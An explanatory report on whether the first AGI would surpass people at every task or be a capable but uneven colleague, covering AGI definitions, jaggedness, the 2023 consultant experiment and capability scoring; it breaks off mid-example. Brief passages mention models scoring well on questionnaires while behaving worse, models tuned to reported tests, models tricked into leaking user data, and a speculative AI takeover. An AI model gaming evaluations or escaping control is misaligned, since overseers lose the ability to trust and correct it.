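# Would the first AGI surpass people at every task, or be a capable colleague with gaps?

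## The two forecasts and the comparison with a gifted but awkward specialist

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with broad intellectual ability, unlike a chess program or a route planner, which does one job. Definitions vary. The working definition here, unless another is named, is AI that is about as good as most human experts at most intellectual work done on a computer. Researchers who expect AGI soon disagree about what it will look like. Some expect a system that surpasses people at everything, either when it arrives or very soon after. Others expect a capable colleague with gaps, which would be brilliant at some work, poor at other work that people find easy, and in need of direction. The first view is the all-round forecast, and the second is the uneven forecast.

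Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best people in practically every field, a stronger notion than AGI. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote of a machine that could outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, he argued, the machine would build better machines and leave people far behind. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the idea its current name and definition. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) quote both men to criticize the idea that AI advances from narrow AI through human-level AGI to superintelligence.

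An AI system is jagged when its strengths and weaknesses differ sharply from a person's, so that it excels at hard tasks but fails at some easy ones. The metaphor comes from a 2023 experiment with consultants, and Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early days, helped spread it. The newsletter Latent Space reproduces his example of models that could solve complex mathematics problems but gave the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger.

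A system's capability floor is its level on the tasks it does worst, and its ceiling is its level on the tasks it does best. Dominic Coey observes in *On Jaggedness* (2026) that people's outlooks on AI tend to depend on which one they watch. The ceiling has risen continuously, so people who watch it see fast progress. Those who watch the floor see slow progress in the same systems, because every model up to May 2026, when Coey was writing, still made basic mistakes on some tasks.

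### How the definition shifts the answer

Coey describes a system by its skill on each of *n* tasks, compared with human skill on the same tasks. Here, *r* is the AI's skill on a task divided by a competent person's. A definition of AGI that covers all tasks requires *r* to be at least 1 on every one. A definition that covers most valuable work requires this only on tasks that together account for more than half the value, and one limited to computer work excludes physical tasks.

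People in the field use all of these definitions. In Dwarkesh Patel's October 2025 interview *AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy recalled that when OpenAI started, AGI meant a system that could do any economically valuable task at human level or better. OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work", according to the survey of definitions in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). Changing "any" to "most" allows a system with serious gaps to count as AGI. Karpathy says the first concession people make is to leave out physical work. He considers this a large concession because he guesses that only 10 to 20 per cent of the economy is work that someone could do from home.

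Two more definitions come from forecasters. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner defines AGI as a system that could automate basically all jobs that people can do remotely. The computer scientist Boaz Barak uses a less demanding definition in *The shape of AGI* (2023).

| Bar for AGI | Who sets it | What a system could still do badly |
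|---|---|---|
| Any economically valuable task | Karpathy, recalling early OpenAI | Nothing that people get paid for |
| "Pretty much any cognitive task" | Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, in the survey by Goldfeder and colleagues | Physical work |
| Basically all remote jobs | Aschenbrenner | Physical work, and jobs that require presence |
| Most economically valuable work | OpenAI's charter | Whatever makes up the remaining minority of work |
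| Most tasks in most remote jobs, at above-median level | Barak | Physical work, some jobs entirely, and some tasks in every job |

Under the strictest bar, the all-round forecast is true almost by definition. Coey explains that if a system's profile is very jagged and its lowest point has only just reached human level, its average and its peaks are already far above that level. The first system to qualify would therefore be close to superintelligence, because nobody would have counted it as AGI any earlier. Barak's bar makes the uneven forecast true just as easily, since a system would pass it while still failing at many tasks. The two sides have a substantive dispute only once they agree on a bar between these two and ask which gaps remain, how deep they are and what happens to them.

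### From preschooler to automated researcher

Aschenbrenner's chart is the best-known picture of the all-round forecast. Its line shows effective compute, which combines the computing power used to train a model with gains from better algorithms. The right-hand side marks stages of human development, with GPT-2 (2019) at preschooler, GPT-3 (2020) at elementary schooler and GPT-4 (2023) at smart high schooler. Extended to 2027, the line reaches an automated AI researcher or engineer.

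Aschenbrenner bases this forecast on an estimate that computing power for the largest models grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold, and that better algorithms contribute about as much again. Effective compute, which combines the two, grew by some 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He estimates that it will grow by another 3 to 6 in the four years after GPT-4, with a best guess of 5, or a hundred-thousandfold. He reasons that if the earlier increase took models from preschooler to high schooler, a similar one should take them from high schooler to outperforming people with doctorates.

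Aschenbrenner acknowledges gaps in the models of 2024. He calls GPT-4 "somewhat uneven" and attributes most of its failures to "hobbling", meaning that the model has the ability but something obvious keeps it from using it. GPT-4 had no long-term memory, could barely use a computer and answered without first working through the problem. It resembled a smart new hire five minutes into the job, who has not read the company's documents or met the team. His solution is to give the model the background a new colleague would absorb, train it to work on a problem for the equivalent of weeks or months, and let it operate a computer as a person does.

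The result is the drop-in remote worker, an AI that could take over a remote employee's job with no change to how the work is organised. It would join the company's message channels, use the same software as everybody else and work independently for weeks to finish a project. Aschenbrenner predicts that AI's economic effect could therefore come as a jump. Firms have to rebuild their workflows to use weaker systems, which is slow and tedious, and the drop-in worker may arrive before they have finished.

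Aschenbrenner expects automated researchers to close whatever gaps remain at that point. He allows that robotics may take longer and that regulation may slow adoption in medicine and law. But he thinks millions of AI researchers could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less, remove the remaining obstacles to automation, and reach superintelligence soon after. This careful version of the all-round forecast is therefore compatible with a first AGI that has weaknesses, as long as they have a few shared causes that engineers can fix. Aschenbrenner also attaches wide error bars to his forecast, since training data could run out, or the work on hobbling could stall and produce expert chatbots instead of the expert coworkers he expects.

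The weak point is the use of school grades as the vertical axis. A grade is a useful summary of a child because a child's abilities mostly rise together. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a former OpenAI board member, calls it "my least favorite Y-axis of all time" in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk from October 2025. Her counterexample is the models of late 2024. The best of them answered about half the questions on GPQA, a set of doctorate-level science problems that are hard to solve by searching the web, but struggled to tell whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice, a mix of abilities that fits no school grade. Karpathy also rejected education level as a measure of progress when Patel suggested it.

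### The case for lasting gaps

Barak had made the opposing argument a year before the chart appeared. He too assumed that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of computing power, but he denied that one number describes capability. A model at half of human performance in some job has some skills above the human level and others far below it, and more computing power improves them unequally. His example was GPT-4, which scored above the median on many school-leaving exams but could not tell when it had lost at noughts and crosses. A job also requires many skills, so their average climbs slowly even if each skill emerges abruptly. Barak concluded that AI would stay "incomparable to humans" for an extended period even after AGI, and that firms would reorganise around its skill profile because no drop-in replacement would be available.

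Knight Lee (2024), in *The first AGI may be a good engineer but bad strategist*, proposed that the first AGI may lag in long-range judgement because developers can train what they can evaluate, and judgement is hard to evaluate. An engineering design either works or fails, often quickly, whereas testing long-range judgement means letting a decision play out for years. Evolution selected strongly for good judgement in people over hundreds of thousands of years. It selected only weakly for engineering ability, since one person's invention of the spear benefited everyone who could copy it. Humans may therefore be as bad at engineering, by absolute standards, as they are at mental arithmetic, and a machine could surpass them at engineering early while still lacking wisdom.

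It is a short blog post with no data, and Lee allows that a system with mediocre instincts might still decide well by thinking much longer and with less ego. Seth Herd disputed the main step in the comments, arguing that people study other people's successes and failures instead of relying mainly on how their own strategies turn out, and that an AI can read that record faster than anyone. Lee conceded the point in part, but answered that the record is biased because people pass on surprising stories and stories that flatter their beliefs, so a reader already needs some judgement to learn from it. Herd expected a mind free of the limits of biology to outpace people quickly in all domains.

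Toner's talk is the fullest statement of the uneven forecast. She accepts that AI may in the long run surpass people at most or all things, and that it may be very disruptive in the short run. Her claim concerns the road between: AI may go on improving while it goes on failing in important ways, and the order in which abilities arrive will shape what happens. Toner gives these causes of unevenness:

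- Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, works best where a reward is easy to define, as in mathematics and code, and poorly for business strategy or event planning.
- A code base is text that anyone can paste into a model's input, while much office work depends on clumsy internal systems, outdated guidance and knowing whom to ring.
- A research group can use AI with nobody trying to sabotage it, whereas a public website or an army has to expect people who will.
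- Physical work lags, and so does desk work that draws on physical experience, such as advice from a chemist with decades at the bench.
- Holding the trust of many people with different interests over years is much harder than a one-to-one exchange by text.

The philosopher Susan Schneider reaches a similar forecast by classifying AI systems. As Chilson and Schwitzgebel present her scheme, "hyperintelligent" AI is either superintelligence or a "savant" system, which far surpasses people in some applications and falls far below them in others. Schneider classes chatbots such as ChatGPT as savants because they are too broad to count as narrow AI and too deficient to pass for a normal adult. She warns that anyone who waits for AI to act just like us before worrying about superintelligence may be caught off guard. Chilson and Schwitzgebel share the forecast but have reservations about the label,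 because many people who are called savants object to the word, and "specialist" makes the same point without it.

### How far the specialist comparison holds

The comparison is with a gifted expert who has deep skill, takes instructions literally, has a weak sense of what others want and needs a good manager. The comparison holds much better for some of these traits than for others.

The comparison fits the models' deep skill well, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, offered an explanation of where that skill comes from in Patel's interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* in November 2025. He described two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would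 expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever said that models resemble the first student, only more so, because developers collect every competition problem and then generate more. He suspects that companies choose such training with the tests they will report in mind. If a model also generalises poorly from what it has practised, it will score highly on those tests but do everyday work clumsily.

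Karpathy gave a small, often-repeated example of literal reading on 20 April at *AI Ascent 2026*, an event hosted by the investment firm Sequoia. Dubach reports in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* that Karpathy was puzzled that Anthropic's model Opus 4.7 could restructure a hundred-thousand-line code base and would still advise him to walk to a car wash 50 metres away. The advice is reasonable for the distance but overlooks that he needs to bring the car. Karpathy's explanation, which matches Toner's item on rewards, is that models improve most where a computer can check the answer, and that their other strengths depend on what the laboratories happen to put into training.

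The comparison is doubtful where it suggests that AI has a weak sense of what others want. Toner says that AI is already very good at building a relationship with one person by text, and Coey lists social cognition, including the ability to infer what others think, among the skills where AI has steadily matched or passed people. The weakness is narrower than social awkwardness, and appears when a request depends on unwritten facts about an organisation, when several parties want different things, or when somebody means harm. The last of these is a problem of gullibility, which many charming people share. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, posted in December 2025, Karpathy described models as both genius polymaths and confused schoolchildren, seconds away from being tricked into leaking a user's data.

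Karpathy told Patel to think of an agent as an employee or intern. An agent is an AI system that uses tools such as a browser to take many steps towards a goal. He expected call centres, for instance, to hand perhaps 80 per cent of the volume to AI, while people handled the rest and supervised teams of five AI systems. Barak went further and doubted that AI's advantage would ever lie in strategic leadership.

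The comparison with a human specialist misleads in several ways, and the most practical is memory. A specialist remembers last week's work, but Karpathy said of the agents of October 2025, "You can't just tell them something and they'll remember it." They lacked continual learning, which is lasting improvement from experience after a system has been put to work. Aschenbrenner's new hire becomes useful within a month, but a system without continual learning, or some substitute for it, would start each day knowing no more about the job than it did on the first. Sutskever considers this so important that he redefines the goal. He told Patel that a human being "is not an AGI", because people start with little knowledge and learn on the job. His superintelligence is like an eager and very able fifteen-year-old who can learn to be a programmer or a doctor. On that view, the first such system would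 arrive with enormous gaps and fill them at work, which doesn't fit either forecast neatly.

Human experts also fail, but in ways their colleagues can anticipate. They learn, for example, that a brilliant statistician should not run client meetings. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call typical human intelligence "familiar" and that of AI "strange", because AI combines superhuman insight with errors that few people would make, sometimes within a single field. Their example is an image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle. Coey worries that institutions' checks and qualifications, which exist to catch human patterns of weakness, may miss alien ones.

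A human specialist's blind spots change little in a year, but coding agents seem to have improved much faster. In October 2025 Karpathy thought that agents "just don't work" as employees and that repairing them would take about a decade. By 26 February 2026, in a post that Willison (2026) quotes, he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". They could now stay coherent through large and long tasks, which is one of the three repairs on Aschenbrenner's list. This supports the all-round forecast, though coding is the field where rewards are easiest to check. Two months after that post, models still had trouble with the car wash example.

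### Does intelligence have a scale?

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's essay *Jagged Intelligence*, in The Yale Review, opens with a question that the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski asked about chatbots in 2023: if this is not human intelligence, what is its nature? Chilson and Schwitzgebel answer that it is a mistake to look for a place on the human scale, because there is no scale. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Somebody would have to sort the innumerable goals and environments into types and weight each type to turn performance across them into one number. For any choice of types and weights, many others that are at least as good would produce a different ranking.

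Suppose a system scores 95 on proofs and 40 on event planning, and a person scores 60 and 75. With equal weights, both average 67.5, so the system would count as more intelligent if proofs had slightly more weight, and the person would if event planning did.

This argument seriously weakens Aschenbrenner's chart, whose right-hand side is such a scale. It weakens the all-round forecast less, because if the machine's score on event planning were 80, it would beat the person under every possible weighting. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence doesn't need a common scale either, since it requires superiority in each domain separately. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's further claim that an uneven system is much more likely than a general superintelligence rests on a separate premise, that people will keep some advantages for as long as human and machine architectures differ. A different architecture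 is good evidence for a different profile of abilities, but it doesn't settle whether the lowest point of that profile will stay below the human level. Coey's list of evolved skills that AI has already matched, from recognising faces to producing language, counts against assuming that it will.

Goldfeder and colleagues make a related argument that, because resources are limited, a system that spreads its effort over everything will lose to one that specialises. They consider people specialised too, and cite Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human chess player, who is poor at chess by a computer's standards. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis objected that a brain can in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. The reply is that nobody has enough of these. However, the argument only compares general machines with specialised ones, so it gives no reason to think that a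 person would beat either, and the Carlsen example suggests the opposite.

The uneven forecast has a similar problem. "A colleague about as good as an expert" is also a summary across tasks, and the number of gaps depends on how finely the work is divided. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject both camps' favourite evidence, holding that one absurd error cannot refute a system's general ability and one excellent exam result cannot establish it. Comparison is still possible for a stated purpose, over a stated list of tasks. "Most intellectual work done on a computer" is vague, but it names a range of tasks within which one can count the gaps.

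### Arrival, duration and direction

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one, though the evidence can settle them separately: what AGI is good and bad at when it arrives, how long the gaps last, and whether the gaps mean it needs human direction.

The two camps disagree less about AGI's arrival than they seem to. Aschenbrenner concedes that the models he knew had uneven abilities and that robotics lags, while Toner concedes that progress is rapid. The relevant evidence is a capability profile, which compares a system's scores across many kinds of task with human scores at the point when the system crosses whichever threshold for AGI one has chosen.

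The two forecasts differ on how long the gaps will last. Aschenbrenner expects automated research to close them within a year or so. Toner describes that expectation as a typical way of assuming jaggedness away, but adds that those who hold it might be right. The answer depends on what causes a given gap. If the cause is missing memory or clumsy tools, more and faster researchers should help. If it is slow feedback, as Lee argues for strategy, even a thousand researchers may still have to wait for real-world results, unless Herd is right that the lessons have already been written down.

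A lasting gap doesn't automatically mean a human in charge, either. Coey models a job as a sequence of tasks, each with a probability of success, so the chance of finishing the job is the product of those probabilities. If each of ten steps has a 99 per cent chance of success, the chance of finishing is about 90 per cent. Lowering one step to 50 per cent reduces that to about 46 per cent, and having a person do that step with a 95 per cent chance of success raises it to about 87 per cent. This is the arithmetic behind human-AI teams, in which a person covers the system's weak spots. Toner expects such teams to stay valuable for quite a long time. The arithmetic assumes that someone can separate the weak step from the rest. In messy jobs the strong and weak parts are mixed together, and the person may have to check everything.

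In the same model, nobody needs to steer the system when success is easy to recognise and one success is enough, as with a proof, because the system can fail many times. Coey adds that an AI able to predict its own weak steps could decide for itself when to call a person in, so people would do tasks within the job but no longer run it. A system that needs direction also may not accept it. Lee, who expects the first AGI to be a poor strategist, warns that a system able to engineer self-replicating machines might take over with no more strategic sense than a chatbot has.

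## The 2023 experiment with consultants

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group realistic work and measured how access to GPT-4 changed the results. Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School, a member of the team, recalls in One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI* that he and his co-authors invented the term "jagged frontier". The frontier is the border between what a system can and can't do, and two tasks that look equally hard to a person may lie on opposite sides of it.

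### Gains inside the frontier, losses outside it

The researchers randomly assigned 758 consultants to three groups. One worked without AI, one used GPT-4, and one used GPT-4 after brief training in writing instructions for it. Random assignment matters because keen users of AI may be better or worse consultants to begin with, which would distort a simple comparison of users with non-users.

About half of the participants did work that the researchers expected GPT-4 to handle well. They developed a new shoe for a neglected market through 18 tasks, including brainstorming, market analysis and writing a press release. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2 per cent more tasks than those without it, worked about 25 per cent faster and produced work of about 40 per cent higher quality. The version later published in *Organization Science* puts the quality gain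 at 32 per cent. Consultants who had scored below average on an earlier task without AI improved by 43 per cent, and those above average by 17 per cent.

The researchers gave the other half a problem designed to lie outside the frontier. The consultants had to advise a fictional clothing company on which of its brands to invest in. The sales figures alone seemed to give the answer, but remarks in interviews changed how a careful reader would interpret the figures. About 84 per cent of the consultants without AI reached the correct answer, compared with about 70 per cent of those with GPT-4 and about 60 per cent of those with GPT-4 and the training. The two GPT-4 groups averaged 19 percentage points lower than the group without AI.

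Most of these consultants could presumably have solved the problem alone, since most of the comparison group did. They could have ignored GPT-4 if they had known it would be wrong, but nothing in its output indicated that. Graders rated the written recommendations of GPT-4 users more highly, including those that recommended the wrong brand. Relying on the model had made the shoe project faster and better, but it made the brand analysis worse, and the training did not prevent this.

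The experiment doesn't show exactly why people went along with the wrong answer. Some may have found it convincing, while others may have had doubts but not bothered to check. A clearer warning would help the first group but do little for the second.

### How people divide the work

The 2023 study described two styles of working with AI. "Centaurs" did some parts of a job themselves and gave the rest to the model, while "cyborgs" passed the work back and forth with it throughout. *Cyborgs, Centaurs and Self-Automators* (2025), by Randazzo, Lifshitz and colleagues, several of them from the original team, examined how 244 consultants had used GPT-4. About 60 per cent were cyborgs, 14 per cent were centaurs, and 27 per cent were "self-automators", who handed over nearly the whole job and engaged little with the result. Dividing the work cleanly, as people often imagine human-AI teams doing,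 was therefore the least common style, even though consultants break problems into parts for a living.

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on teamwork with 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company. Individuals with AI did as well at developing product ideas as two-person teams without it. Without AI, technical staff proposed technical solutions and commercial staff proposed commercial ones, but both groups produced more balanced proposals when they used it. The AI served as a general assistant that filled gaps in people's expertise, which is close to the reverse of a gifted specialist who needs people to fill its gaps.

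In *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), Harang Ju and Sinan Aral paired some participants with another person and others with an AI agent to make advertisements. People working with the agent spent less time editing text directly and more time discussing what to produce. They each produced more, and their text was better, but pairs of humans made better images. The division of labour changed in much the same way for text and images, although the agent was good only at text.

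Adding a person to an AI does not always improve the results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult cases. Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent, against 74 per cent for those with conventional resources only, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 percentage points above the doctors with conventional resources. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together tended to improve performance when the person was the stronger partner and to reduce it when the AI was.

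This is a problem for both forecasts. An AI colleague with gaps needs a person to cover them, but people also misjudge when to step in. They accepted wrong AI answers in the brand analysis and rejected correct ones in the diagnoses.

### Which weaknesses lasted

The frontier has moved a long way since 2023. Mollick wrote in December 2025 that hard mathematics, famously outside the frontier until recently, had become something AI was very good at. In an interview with Sana Labs, he was asked about models that could win gold at mathematics Olympiads well before ChatGPT could reliably count the r's in "strawberry", and he again stressed that the gaps change. In April 2026, the Irish Times' *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate* still described AI as racing ahead in mathematics and programming while struggling elsewhere.

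A list of GPT-4's failures is therefore a poor guide to the models of 2026. Most of those particular weaknesses are gone, but models are still strong in some areas and weak in others. Someone who learned in 2023 not to use AI for calculations would now be missing out on useful help. Watching a model solve hard proofs may also lead people to trust it too much with an easy task of another kind.

### A model of hidden reliability

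In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) asked what such a tool is worth to someone who knows how good it is on average but not at the task in hand. He places all tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI has the correct answers at scattered points and estimates the rest from the nearest known answers on either side. Correct answers change along the line as a random walk does, so an estimate becomes less certain the further it is from a known point.

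In a gap of length *X* between two known points, the expected squared error is zero at both ends, rises to *X*/4 in the middle and averages *X*/6. The basic model also includes λ, the density of known points, which represents the AI's overall capability, and *q*, the user's tolerance for error, which is high when mistakes do little harm or are easy to spot. The value of using the AI on a task is 1 minus the ratio of the expected squared error to *q*, and the value of not using it is zero.

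Gans explains the main result with a bridge whose spans alternate between a safe 2 metres and a dangerous 8 metres, for an average of 5 metres. But a person crossing it spends a fifth of the walk on short spans and four-fifths on long ones, so the average span weighted by distance walked is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. Users likewise encounter an AI's large gaps more often than a count of the gaps would suggest. If known points fall at random, at an average rate of λ per unit of distance, the average gap is 1/λ but the average gap a user encounters is twice as long, 2/λ.

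The average error is then 1/(3λ), and a user who can't tell good answers from bad should adopt the tool only if *q* is at least that large. Doubling λ halves every gap, which makes the tool more reliable everywhere but leaves the long gaps just as long relative to the short ones. Gans uses this to explain why surprising failures persist while benchmark scores rise.

A user who can see errors in advance is much better off, because they can use the tool where it is reliable and work without it elsewhere. Gans calls this calibration. When trusting every answer is worth nothing on average, his formula gives a calibrated user of the same tool about a third (0.34) of the value of one that never erred. The benefit is greatest at that threshold. It shrinks if the tool is much less reliable, because there are few good answers to pick out, or much more reliable, because there are few bad ones to avoid.

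People can also learn a tool's weak spots by testing it. Gans derives a bound on how much uncertainty remains after a given number of tests, and the bound falls slowly when tasks vary in many ways. He calls this a speed limit on mastery, but it is a guarantee for someone who always tests where they are least certain, and it doesn't rule out faster learning. He also describes an "abstention trap", in which people stop using AI for tasks at which it once failed, so they never discover that a newer version can do them.

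The model's doubling of the average gap assumes that a benchmark gives every gap equal weight while users meet tasks spread evenly along the line. A firm whose work falls mostly in well-covered areas would have a better experience than the benchmark predicts. Gans's *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), a retitled version of the paper, states more generally that losses in use exceed losses on the benchmark exactly when an organisation's most frequent tasks are those the system handles worst. It recommends that organisations examine their own mix of tasks before adopting a system and that providers report performance by category. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes profiles and metrics for that purpose.

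### An illustration: two tools that are both 90 per cent accurate

Suppose, using invented numbers, a firm has 100 tasks that each take a person one hour. Two AI tools answer instantly, and both get 90 of the 100 right. Tool A's errors are all in tasks that involve reading a chart, and the staff know this, while Tool B's errors could be in any of the tasks. Checking an answer takes 20 minutes and catches any error, which a person then corrects by redoing the task. An uncaught error takes ten hours to fix.

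| Way of working | Cost with Tool A | Cost with Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Do everything by hand | 100 hours | 100 hours |
| Trust every answer | 100 hours | 100 hours |
| Check every answer | 43 hours | 43 hours |
| Do only the known weak tasks by hand | 10 hours | Not possible |

The two tools would score the same on a benchmark that reports only average accuracy, and they are equally useful to someone who trusts everything or checks everything. But used well, Tool A takes less than a quarter of the time Tool B does, because its weak spots are visible. If checking took 50 minutes instead of 20, the best way to use Tool B would take about 93 hours, and the firm would save almost no time even though the tool is right nine times out of ten.

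The consultants were in the same position as Tool B's users. The table weights all errors equally, so it leaves out another disadvantage of unevenness. Gans shows that when large errors do disproportionate damage, as in law or medicine, a careful buyer may prefer a tool that performs worse on average but has fewer extreme failures.

### From an assistant to AGI

GPT-4 in 2023 was far from AGI under any of the usual definitions, so its failure at one business case is almost no evidence about which tasks an AGI would fail. The researchers picked that case, a brand analysis, because they expected GPT-4 to fail at it. The result therefore shows that such tasks existed and could do harm, but not how common they were. Participants also worked for only a few hours on set exercises, whereas the forecasts concern whole projects and jobs.

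Gans's result about scale is weaker evidence for lasting gaps than it first appears. Relative unevenness survives in his model because he assumes that new knowledge is added at random, but developers can choose where to add it. The model implies that the best place for one more known point is the middle of the longest gap, where the benefit grows with the square of the gap's length. It also implies that closing gaps becomes more worthwhile relative to general improvement as a system grows more capable. Someone who expects the first AGI to surpass people at every task could argue from this that developers will smooth out the frontier. But developers would first have to find the gaps, and on a benchmark that weights every gap equally, closing the largest would raise their score no more than closing any other.

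The difficulty of knowing when to trust the system carries over better, and it may get worse as systems improve. Someone using a tool that fails one time in ten soon sees a failure and learns from it. But a tool that fails one time in a hundred has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 checks in a row, so even a diligent user could conclude that it never fails. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) extend this concern to the whole economy, arguing that the cost of automating work is falling faster than the cost of verifying it, so people's capacity to check work replaces intelligence as the limit on growth.

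In April 2025, Mollick suggested that OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 could credibly count as "Jagged AGI" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He described them as superhuman in enough areas to change how people work, but unreliable enough that it often took human expertise to find out where they worked. Unlike the manager of a gifted specialist, people directing such a system first have to find out what it is bad at, and the consultants show that professional skill in the task may not be enough for that.

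Coey raised the possibility that an AI could predict its own weak steps. That ability would turn Tool B into Tool A, even if its accuracy never changed. The AI would still be jagged, but people could plan around the gaps. The 2023 experiment can't show how soon that will happen, because GPT-4 presented its wrong answers as fluently as its right ones.

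## Scoring a model against people, and the AGI claims of 2026

The consultants in the 2023 experiment had no list of what GPT-4 was bad at. Psychologists identify people's strengths and weaknesses with test batteries that score memory, reasoning and other abilities separately. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) adapts those batteries to AI. Its 33 authors include the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models.

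"A Definition of AGI" describes AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. That is a lower level than the expert ability in this report's working definition, but the requirement is stricter in another way, because a system has to reach that level on every ability and not just in most work.

### Ten abilities and one score

The list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built over a century by giving people many tests and seeing which scores rise and fall together. One standard version has 16 broad abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains that Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones, such as touch and smell. They drew their ten from the rest, and each is worth 10 points.

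| Ability | Example of a test | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find a warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
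| Long-term memory storage | Name a person met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | Find the path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | Transcribe a talk; pick the higher of two notes | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React to a signal; draw circles with a mouse | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 earned 36 of the 40 points for knowledge, literacy, mathematics and reasoning, but only 21 of the 60 points for everything else. Full marks represent a highly proficient educated adult, so a model earns no extra points for exceeding that level. GPT-5 already had all 10 points for mathematics, so a successor that could solve research problems would also get 10. The total can therefore rise only when a model fills a gap, which makes it a fairly good measure of what the two forecasts disagree about. Readers can learn little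 from it about how far a system's best abilities exceed human ones.

The zero for long-term memory storage is the most striking result, and it matches Karpathy's complaint that agents did not remember what people told them. Developers work around this by giving the model very long inputs, such as an entire code base, or by attaching a search tool. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that long inputs are expensive and fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

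However, someone with a poor memory and a good diary can still hold down a job, so an AI's notes may deserve some credit. The definition leaves this largely to the tester. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) lists the treatment of memory as one of several open choices, along with how to adapt human tests to machines, weight the abilities and combine them.

Those choices affect the result. If memory storage counted double, GPT-5's score would fall from 57 to about 52 per cent. Multiplying the ten scores instead of adding them would give a score of zero. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that strengths elsewhere should not cancel out an extreme deficiency in one faculty, because in people such a deficiency usually impairs everything else. Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this. They point out that a system with 90 per cent overall and nothing for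 memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and recommend publishing all ten scores with the total.

There is also some evidence that a single number describes models less well than it used to. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) reports Krakauer's analysis of scores on four benchmarks. In 2023 and 2024, one underlying dimension accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in scores, so a model that did well on one test nearly always did well on the others. That share fell to 64 per cent with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Four benchmarks are not many, but the fall fits Barak's argument against a single scale.

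The same paper warns against assuming that human tests measure the same thing in a machine. When researchers ranked language models by their scores on human psychological questionnaires, the ranking did not match how the models behaved on related tasks. Models that scored as less sexist or racist tended to behave in more sexist or racist ways. A model can easily give the approved answer to a question about attitudes, so the warning applies less to a test of arithmetic.

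Nobody seems to have updated the official scores. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, published in November, still used the scores from 2025. The best-known profile of AI against human abilities is therefore more than a year old, too old to serve as a description of current models.

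### The jaggedness index

A total out of 100 measures how much a system can do. Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, wanted a separate measure of how uneven it is. They start by placing the model's score on each task within the spread of human scores:

*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*

Here *x* is the model's score, *μ* is the human average and *σ* is the standard deviation of people's scores, which measures how widely they vary. A *z* of 1 means the model scored one standard deviation above the human average. Some models are so far ahead of people on some tasks that a single result would outweigh the rest, so the researchers clip *z* at a limit *C*. With *C* = 3, any value above 3 becomes 3 and any value below −3 becomes −3.

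The jaggedness index *J* is the standard deviation of the clipped values across all *N* tasks:

*J* = √[ (1/*N*) × Σ (*z* − *z̄*)² ]

where *z̄* is their average. An index of zero means that the model is equally far above or below people on every task. People are uneven too, but that does not count as jaggedness here, because the model is smooth if its peaks and valleys match the human ones.

Morris and colleagues work through an example with two tasks. AIME 2025 is a difficult school mathematics competition scored out of 15, and ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles.

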